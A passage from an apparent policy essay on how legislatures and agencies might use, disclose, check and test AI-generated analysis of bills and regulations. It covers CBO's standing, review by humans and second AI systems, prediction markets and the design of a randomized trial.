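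Lawsuits also favor people with a lot at stake. Suppose a rule costs 50 companies $2 million each and gives 20 million people a benefit worth $10 each. The benefits are twice the costs. A $1 million lawsuit against the rule could make sense for a single company, but nobody would spend that much to protect $10. Groups can overcome this by pooling money, and states and environmental organizations brought the case that ended the zero value for carbon emissions. Judges can also strike down a badly reasoned repeal, as the Supreme Court did in 1983 when the government dropped a requirement for airbags and automatic seat belts.

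### Why Congress still uses CBO's numbers

The Congressional Budget Office can't return or block a bill, and nobody can sue over its budget estimates. Congress has still used them since 1975, even though some have been badly wrong.

This is probably largely because CBO serves both parties. The leaders of the House and Senate appoint its director, and the law requires them to disregard party. CBO sends each published estimate to the bill's sponsor and to the senior member of each party on the relevant committees, and posts it online at about the same time, so neither party gets a private copy in advance. CBO also makes no recommendations, so a member can accept its cost estimate and still vote either way.

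CBO also publishes much of its method, though not its work on unpublished proposals. In 2025 it released 51 data files, computer code, and reports on the accuracy of its past projections, and it answered 37 written questions from members of Congress after hearings. Critics can therefore challenge a specific assumption instead of accusing CBO of bias.

Another explanation is that Congress's budget rules require an official number. A majority that replaced CBO with a friendlier office would have to accept that office's successor after losing an election. CBO's authority also has limits, as the Senate's choice of baseline in 2025 showed. There is only one CBO, so it is hard to know how much of its standing comes from its habits and how much from the rules. An AI system that advised members how to vote, or answered only to the majority, would start without either of the first two advantages.

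### Challenging AI that nobody has disclosed

The law professor Bridget Dooling argues that current American law may not be able to police AI in rulemaking (Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). She reasons that litigants can't challenge a rule over an agency's misuse of AI unless they know the agency used it, but agencies don't acknowledge AI use in specific rules and readers can't reliably detect it. Courts also apply a "presumption of regularity", which means they assume officials did their jobs properly unless someone has evidence otherwise.

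Evidence of how officials used AI sometimes comes out by accident. In 2025 DOGE staff asked ChatGPT to judge, in fewer than 120 characters each, whether humanities grants fell under diversity programs that officials wanted to cut. According to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, this became public through a lawsuit over the canceled grants. People affected by a slanted forecast may not realize they have something to sue about, as people who lose a grant do.

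One reply to Dooling is that a bad analysis is bad whoever wrote it, and a challenger can attack an invented citation without knowing where it came from. This applies only to errors visible in the published text, which might look sound even if an official gave the model leading instructions or ran it twenty times and kept the best answer.

Existing law may already require more disclosure than agencies provide. Courts have long made agencies explain the assumptions and methods of their mathematical models. In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis infer from these older cases, not from a ruling about AI, that an agency relying on a language model must explain how it chose the model, what instructions it gave and how it checked the results.

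Agencies have a reason not to disclose their use of AI. An essay on Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, suggests that learning about AI use could tip an already suspicious judge against a rule. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright*, which supports using AI to find rules to cut, also says a court could reject a rule over AI errors, even minor ones. Because disclosure carries this legal risk, a voluntary disclosure policy would probably miss the cases that matter most.

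Agencies often respond to such worries by promising to keep a "human in the loop" who checks what the AI produces. Dooling, in *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, considers this far too weak. DOGE's plan gave lawyers 30 minutes for each proposed or final rule. Dooling argues that officials who owe the public reasons must write those reasons themselves, including the regulatory analysis, because writing is how people discover that an idea doesn't work. She thinks even editing a machine's draft is too little, since a busy editor tends to accept the draft's framing.

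Officials have always signed documents that subordinates drafted, though, and *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* treats language models as something like junior staff. It recommends that reviewers see the instructions behind every output and have enough time to check it. It also advises against using a model where checking the answer would take as much work as producing it. Forecasts may fail that last test. Someone can check a model's arithmetic in an hour, but checking its estimate of how an industry will respond to a law may mean redoing the study.

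### What parliaments require

In the European Parliament, staff have had to label AI-assisted work since 2024, but members don't have to say when AI helped write an amendment. Officials are worried about a sharp rise in AI-written amendments, some of which refer to laws that don't exist. In one case, the Parliament's lawyers needed two days to prove that an AI tool had given a member wrong legal advice. Stanciuc (2026), in *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*, reports that the administration will soon present new guidelines that would ask people to be open about using AI, keep sensitive files out of public tools and check all work before it goes out. Making the guidelines binding on members may require a change to the Parliament's rules of procedure, which members would have to approve.

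Chile's Chamber of Deputies is stricter. It requires color-coded declarations of AI involvement and bars anyone from citing a fully automated document as an official source, however good the document is. The rule is easy to understand, but the color doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the text. A clerk could make a fully automated document citable by changing a few sentences.

Mark Egge, who spoke at a meeting of American state legislatures in July 2026, thinks blanket requirements for human review are becoming outdated and that review should depend on what is at stake. Rey takes him to mean that fewer decisions would need human review each year as AI systems built up a record of reliability. She contrasts this with a proposal from the POPVOX Foundation, which publishes her newsletter, to reserve some functions, such as voting and signing, permanently for humans.

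How fast review could safely shrink depends on how fast a record builds up. If people check n outputs and find no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below roughly

3/n

After 300 correct outputs, the error rate is probably below 1 percent, assuming that the checkers would have noticed any errors and that future work resembles the sample. A parliament could check 300 bill summaries in a few weeks. For forecasts it would need 300 laws with measured effects, and OMB found only 47 such rules when it looked back over decades of American regulation. The count also starts again whenever the supplier replaces the model. Egge's approach could work fairly soon for summaries, but there is no comparable way yet to earn an exemption for forecasts.

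### What a challenger needs

A label that says "AI-assisted" tells an opponent of a bill that there may be something to challenge. Actually challenging the analysis takes more.

| Material | What a challenger can do with it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version | Test the system the sponsor used and not its successor |
| The full instructions | See whether the sponsor asked a leading question |
| The data and sources | Check the facts and look for missing studies |
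| A record of every run | Find out whether the sponsor published only the best result |
| A way to rerun the analysis | See whether another baseline or discount rate changes the answer |

Some of this will be hard to get because suppliers retire old models and some data are confidential. A legislature could reduce the first problem by using a model whose weights it can download and keep, though such models may be weaker than the best commercial ones.

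A legislature can also make an AI's cost estimate easier to challenge by asking for a spreadsheet instead of only a total. If the model just gives a figure of $400 million for a bill, a challenger can't follow its reasoning, because it generally isn't possible to understand how current systems reach their conclusions, as an AI expert told Bloomberg's Lee. If the model instead builds a spreadsheet that multiplies 8,000 firms by $50,000, a challenger who thinks there are 12,000 firms can change one cell and get $600 million without having to understand the AI.

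### Is a second AI an independent reviewer?

With so much more analysis to check, legislatures will be tempted to have one AI system review another's work. Unlike a sponsor's staff, the reviewing system would have no stake in the bill. But it may make the same mistakes as the system that wrote the analysis, and so fail to catch them.

Suppose 20 of 100 analyses contain a serious error, and each AI reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors it can recognize. In the table's last column, half the errors come from a mistaken assumption that all the models share, so no AI reviewer can recognize them.

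| AI reviewers | Errors left if the models' mistakes are unrelated | Errors left if the models share half of them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| One | 4 | 12 |
| Two | about 1 | about 10 |
| Three | about 0 | about 10 |

When reviewers share the same errors, the second and third add confidence but almost nothing else. *Some First Principles* advises officials to ask a model the same question more than once and to trust an answer more when the outputs agree. This helps catch random errors, but not errors that the outputs share.

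Models from different companies share errors too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of this agreement was chance. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Two models estimating the cost of a bill would seldom arrive at the same wrong number, but they could easily overlook the same side effect.

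Human reviewers also share errors, since most government economists learned from similar textbooks. A reviewer, human or AI, is more useful with information the author didn't have. For most of the rules that researchers later checked, EPA's analysts had misjudged how firms would comply, and a plant manager might have corrected them.

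## Designing and testing an AI analysis requirement for a legislature

A legislature that orders AI analyses has to decide which bills they cover, who runs the system and what happens to the results. Published guidance on AI in policymaking helps with only some of these choices.

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* recommends control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Under these principles, officials should choose their own model and data, stay able to work without them, and name a person who answers for each decision the model contributes to. Rigour means checking the model's output against original sources and expert judgment. Officials can check a statement about current law against the original source, but a forecast has no such source. The principles also don't cover which bills to analyze, who picks the discount rate or how to compare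 forecasts with results.

The IPU's *About the Guidelines* recommends small pilots with manageable risks and robust human oversight. Williamson's *Maturity Framework for AI in Parliaments* (2025), written for the IPU, ranks parliaments from level 0 (informal use) to level 5 (global leadership). It places bill analysis at level 3 and places impact assessment and "legislative outcome prediction" at level 4, which also calls for audits of accuracy. Its sample metrics include the number of AI applications in use and staff test scores, but none compares a forecast with the law's actual effects.

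According to the UAE Cabinet, the UAE white paper leaves the decision to people at every critical point, under a framework called "Sovereign Governance-in-the-Loop", and sets up a process for piloting new uses of AI. Pinsent Masons reports that the paper also prioritizes making law coherent over making it faster. Neither account mentions anyone outside the government who would check the forecasts, and an official who sees only the system's own figures has little to check them against.

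### Which bills, and at what stage

A legislature could require analysis of every bill, only bills above a certain size, or only those that a committee or a minority of members asks to have analyzed. If every bill is analyzed, sponsors can't avoid analysis, but no office could properly check 2,000 analyses a year. A size threshold focuses checking on large bills but gives sponsors a reason to keep their bills just below it. Analysis on request would help the opposition, which might also use requests to slow the majority down.

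A workable rule would require a one-page estimate for every bill, and a full analysis for every bill above the threshold and a random 5 percent of those below it. If 1,000 bills fall below the threshold, about 50 will be sampled. If ten of those belong above it, roughly 200 of the 1,000 probably do, and either the short estimates are poor or sponsors are manipulating them. A rising share of bills exempted as urgent would be another warning sign.

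A sponsor who gets the analysis before introducing a bill can still change the bill easily, but because this happens in private, the sponsor can also tailor the bill to get a favorable result from the AI system. An analysis just before the final vote covers the text members will vote on, but it comes too late for most of them to change it. Analysis in committee falls between the two. *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* reports interviews with 24 people in and around that state's legislature, who thought nonpartisan research was used mostly in policy committees and too little elsewhere. The best arrangement is probably a public analysis in committee, updated after every substantial amendment. This arrangement has failed if members usually get the analysis on the day they vote, or if the law that passes differs materially from the last version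 analyzed.

### Who runs the system and whose values it uses

A ministry has the data and the specialists, but it often wrote the bill being analyzed. A contractor can start quickly but wants its contract renewed. A nonpartisan office inside the legislature takes longer to build, but both parties are more likely to trust it. Hahn and Tetlock suggested a similar office for the United States, a Congressional Office of Regulatory Analysis that would compete with the president's reviewers as the Congressional Budget Office does with the Office of Management and Budget on budgets.

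Some evidence suggests that legislators' responses depend on who is addressing them. *Limits of Lobbying* describes four experiments in two American state legislatures between 2016 and 2018, in which a nonpartisan staff member influenced legislators more than a passionate advocate or professional lobbyists did. The office should sometimes produce a rough estimate without the system to check that someone there still can. If nobody can, the legislature has become dependent on the system's supplier.

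Someone also has to set the discount rate, the value of a statistical life and any extra weight for poor households. Experts would choose consistently, but voters can't remove them. If nobody chooses, the model's defaults apply. Rey (2026), in *Governance, Data, Technology*, argues that elected members should take part in decisions about AI for political work such as legislative research. She notes that the IPU, in its latest world survey of 118 parliamentary chambers in 89 countries, mostly makes staff responsible for AI and admits that accountability "remains largely unaddressed".

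Members could vote on a published list of values at the start of each term, and the opposition would be entitled to a second list. The office would report every result under both. If a bill looks good on both lists, members can stop arguing about the values and discuss the forecast. Changes to either list should apply only to bills introduced later, because a majority that changes a value in the week its main bill comes up is probably choosing the value to suit the bill.

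### Advice, a duty to answer, or a veto

The weakest requirement is that members receive the analysis, which they can then ignore. A stronger one makes the sponsor respond in writing to specific findings, such as a finding that a cheaper option would achieve the same result. The strongest blocks any bill that the system forecasts will do more harm than good.

An AI veto would stop some bad bills that would otherwise pass for political reasons, but also many good ones. Suppose 20 of 100 bills are harmful, and the system correctly identifies 80 percent of the harmful bills and 80 percent of the good ones. It would block 16 harmful bills and 16 good ones. A veto also gives sponsors the strongest reason to game the forecast, and it gives power to whoever configures the system. Even the UAE's government rejects that much delegation. The UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026) quotes its secretary-general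 as saying that responsibility and authority "must always remain firmly human".

Requiring sponsors to answer the analysis's findings seems the best starting point, because it takes them little effort and leaves the decision with members. If sponsors start giving the same stock paragraph in reply to different findings, the requirement has become a formality. Under a veto, many bills scoring just above the pass mark would be the warning sign.

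### What to publish and when to check

A legislature can keep early runs of the analysis confidential so that a sponsor can drop a bad idea without embarrassment. It can then release the full log when the sponsor introduces the bill, so that opponents can find mistakes. The CRAFT principles call for fuller disclosure as a model moves from improving the wording to contributing substance, and a forecast is clearly substance. If outsiders who rerun the published analysis regularly get different answers, either the legislature has released too little or the system is unstable.

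The UAE plans to monitor laws in real time. Real-time monitoring finds problems early, but it favors effects that appear quickly, and officials may adjust a law in response to random variation. Fixed review dates, such as one, three and five years after a law takes effect, give slower effects time to appear. But departments often miss these dates, as Britain's have, so the law should also fund the data collection and name who will do the review.

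Checking a random sample costs less than checking everything. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes this approach in a project where people bet on whether published research findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. The organizers could afford to repeat only a few. If each study has a 5 percent chance of selection and a selected study pays 20 times the normal winnings, bettors can expect to earn as much as if every study were repeated, so they have a reason to forecast every study carefully.

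A legislature could pay its AI supplier in the same way. It would check a random 5 percent of forecasts and pay a $200,000 bonus for each accurate one, instead of paying $10,000 for every accurate forecast. The supplier must not know in advance which forecasts the legislature will check, and someone other than the supplier must measure the results. If the legislature keeps postponing checks on its most prominent laws, the sample is no longer random.

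### Prediction markets as an outside check

Hahn and Tetlock proposed using prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay according to a future event and the prices serve as forecasts. For a bill, the government would issue one contract that pays in proportion to net benefits if the bill passes and another that pays in proportion to net benefits if it does not. The difference between the two prices would estimate the bill's effect. Lucas and Mormann later proposed similar markets for climate policies. Some traders might know things that neither the AI system nor the legislature's staff knows.

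Nobody can observe net benefits directly, so Hahn and Tetlock suggested substitutes such as pollution levels, deaths from disease or energy prices. They admitted that good substitutes may be hard to define and presented the idea only as worth exploring.

A more basic objection is that the prices measure correlation rather than causation. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay on a proposal to let such markets choose policies, compares this to studies of vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels die less often, partly because they are richer and thinner. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* makes the same argument, using an example in which an election and a nuclear attack share a common cause.

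Suppose a road safety bill would have no effect. Deaths next year will be either 12,000 or 8,000, with equal chances. Traders don't know which, but members will see early signs before they vote. They pass the bill 80 percent of the time when deaths are heading for 12,000 and 20 percent of the time when deaths are heading for 8,000.

| If the bill | Chance that deaths are high | Deaths the market should forecast |
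|---|---|---|
| Passes | 80 percent | 11,200 |
| Fails | 20 percent | 8,800 |

The market would be right about both numbers, yet anyone who took the difference as the bill's effect would think it killed 2,400 people.

Traders may also have a reason to mislead. In a typical decision market, the organizers cancel trades on options that aren't adopted. A trader can forecast poor results for a good option and lose no money on the false forecast if the legislature rejects that option. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) finds that decision markets can create incentives to misreport and to manipulate the decision. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always choosing the option with the best forecast doesn't reliably reward honesty, but choosing partly at random can, if every option has some chance of being chosen and the payments are adjusted for that chance.

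Using a lottery to decide on bills would sometimes mean adopting an option that forecasters in a decision market expect to be worse, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out, and no parliament is likely to do that. The paper instead proposes paying forecasters for predicting a related outcome that people can observe whatever the decision. For a road bill, that might be the result of a local pilot that will go ahead anyway. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes using decision markets for real decisions as a hard problem.

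Members who know how their colleagues will vote could also trade on that knowledge, and Cato notes that insider trading on prediction markets already worries lawmakers. A firm with $50 million at stake might be willing to lose $1 million to move the price in a market with few traders. Markets are safer as a check on the AI system's baseline. If a bill can't take effect until the year after next, a market on next year's road deaths doesn't depend on the vote and would still show whether informed people disagree with the baseline.

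### A randomized trial

After decades of regulatory impact analysis, researchers still haven't settled whether it improves decisions, largely because they had no comparable proposals that went without it. Legislatures have also missed chances to make such comparisons. Zelizer (2018) notes in *Legislating while Learning* that legislatures added research bureaus, staff and committees during the twentieth century, but knows of no study that collected data before and after these changes, across a range of legislatures, to see whether outcomes improved.

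Experiments inside legislatures are feasible. Zelizer told the Niskanen Center that he worked for a caucus in a Southern state legislature, prepared briefings on 16 real bills, and met about 75 legislators. He randomly assigned which legislators would be briefed on each bill. On average, the briefings increased support for the bills, especially those that members were already inclined to favor. A trial of AI analysis should therefore record how many bills pass, because extra information could make members more willing to vote for bad bills as well as good ones.

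Malesky, Todd and colleagues ran a randomized trial in Vietnam's National Assembly, telling selected delegates what firms and citizens in their provinces thought about an education law. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes a trial of a program that connected researchers with US congressional offices. The trial examined the use of research in legislation. Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, studied state legislators' use of research in public statements. These trials measured what legislators said, wrote or supported, but a trial of AI analysis should also measure the effects of the laws passed.

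The legislature could start by defining which bills are eligible, such as all those that reach a committee and would have at least one measurable effect. Staff would treat closely related bills as one unit, so that an analysis of one doesn't inform the debate on another. Before anyone sees an AI result, committee staff would write down their own forecasts for every eligible bill. The AI system would then forecast the same quantities, and an outside body would store both sets of forecasts with the date.

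A computer randomly assigns half of each committee's bills to receive the AI analysis and half to receive the usual briefing. The same staff deliver both, at the same stage and at similar length. The AI also analyzes the bills that get the usual briefing, but those analyses stay sealed until after the final vote, when the legislature publishes them. Nobody yet knows whether the analyses help, which is the answer to members who object to withholding information that might. Staff should still be free to release a warning about an obvious drafting error. Bills that get such a warning stay in their original group, because moving them would undo the randomization.

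The first outcome is the share of bills that the legislature substantively amends. People who don't know which group a bill was in should judge this, ignoring renumbering and corrected dates. For two equal groups, the number of bills needed in each is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ is the share amended after the usual briefing, and p₂ is the share amended after AI analysis. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size, known as its power. For a rise from 20 to 30 percent, n = 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290.

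| Share amended with AI analysis (20 percent without it) | Bills per group |
|---|---|
| 25 percent | about 1,090 |
| 30 percent | about 290 |
| 40 percent | about 80 |

A legislature with 2,000 bills a year could find 580 eligible ones in a session or two. The European Union would need 12 years at its 2025 pace of 48 ordinary legislative proposals from the Commission's work program. The AI system should stay the same throughout the trial, which is another reason to finish quickly.

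Unofficial AI use would weaken the comparison. If staff or members privately get an equivalent AI analysis for a quarter of the bills in the usual-briefing group, the share amended in that group rises from 20 to 22.5 percent, and the trial needs about 540 bills per group instead of 290. The legislature can't prevent all such use, but it should ask staff and members about it.

*When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (Zelizer 2019) reports that persuading one legislator can lead others to change their minds too. This would blur the difference between groups in a trial that briefed only some members on a bill, so it is better to assign bills than people. Lessons can still carry over from one bill to the next within a committee. Assigning whole committees would reduce this but require many more bills. With 20 bills per committee and a modest tendency for bills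 in the same committee to have similar outcomes (a correlation of 0.05), each group would need about 570 bills from 28 or 29 committees, more than most legislatures have.

Members of different parties may also respond differently. In *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) found such differences in how American state legislators engaged with research materials. Detecting a difference between the effects on government and opposition bills takes about four times as many bills as detecting an overall effect of the same size, so most trials could provide only suggestive evidence of one.

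The usual briefing isn't a full human impact analysis, so the trial can't show whether AI does better than economists who have months to work. A third group with full human analyses could test that, but American agencies have paid roughly $700,000 per analysis, and at that rate 290 would cost about $200 million.

### Why amendments are not enough

An amendment can make a bill worse, for example if it is based on a wrong forecast. AI also makes amendments easier to write, so their number could rise even if nobody understood the bills any better. The trial would also miss any deterrent effect on sponsors, because they wouldn't know which group their bills would join and would prepare all of them with equal care.

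*Proceedings from the 13th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* describes two other measures, a survey of 80 congressional staff about their use of research and a method of coding bills for research evidence. These could show whether analysis reached the people writing laws, but a bill can cite good research and still fail.

A better early measure is whether members fix a bill's known weaknesses. Before the trial assigns a bill to a group, a panel chosen by both parties could list the bill's main weaknesses and seal the list. After the vote, judges who don't know which group the bill was in would count how many of those weaknesses the legislature fixed and how many new ones it added. The panel may be mistaken, but the AI system can't influence its list.

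The trial should compare forecast accuracy separately. Staff and the AI system should each register a final forecast for the text that passes, because nobody can fairly score a forecast of a bill that members later rewrote. The forecasts should name quantities and dates, such as the number of firms that will apply for a permit in the first year. Evaluators can then use a Brier score for probabilities and percentage error for amounts. Scoring forecasts of a law's effect also requires a comparison group. The legislature could create one for a few laws in each half of the trial by starting each law in randomly chosen districts a year before the rest.

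The results of laws after they pass are the most important outcome and the easiest to misread, because AI analysis may change which bills pass. The figures below are invented.

| | Usual briefing | AI analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Bills in the trial | 100 | 100 |
| Bills passed | 50 | 30 |
| Average net benefits per law | $10 million | $15 million |
| Average net benefits per bill in the trial | $5 million | $4.5 million |

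The fair comparison includes every bill in the trial and counts a rejected bill's effect as zero. Someone who looked only at the bills that became law would conclude that AI analysis had improved them by half, and would miss that it also led members to reject so many useful bills that the public ended up slightly worse off. Since a few very large laws could dominate the average, even 580 bills might be too few to show whether the analysis benefits the public.

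### What a small parliament can do

A one-year trial in a parliament with 60 eligible bills a year would have 30 bills in each group. If AI analysis raised the share of bills amended from 20 to 30 percent, the trial would have only about a 15 percent chance of detecting the increase. The share would have to rise to about 53 percent for the trial to have the usual 80 percent chance.

Small parliaments could run one trial together. Ten parliaments with 60 bills each would have enough bills after a year, provided they used the same AI system and the same definition of a substantive amendment, and assigned bills separately within each parliament. The IPU already brings parliamentary staff together to share AI practice and would be well placed to organize the trial. Differences between the parliaments would make the average effect harder to interpret, but comparing them would show whether the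 effect was limited to one political system.

A parliament working alone can still test forecasts. Suppose staff and the AI system each forecast 40 unrelated quantities that the parliament will know within a year, such as spending under a new grant or the number of applicants. If the AI system comes closer on 28 of them, chance is an unlikely explanation. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven in either direction would happen less than 2 percent of the time. For slower effects, the parliament could pick a few laws at random each year and measure their results thoroughly. It would learn from these tests how far to trust the forecasts before giving them any formal role, but not whether AI analysis improves its decisions.
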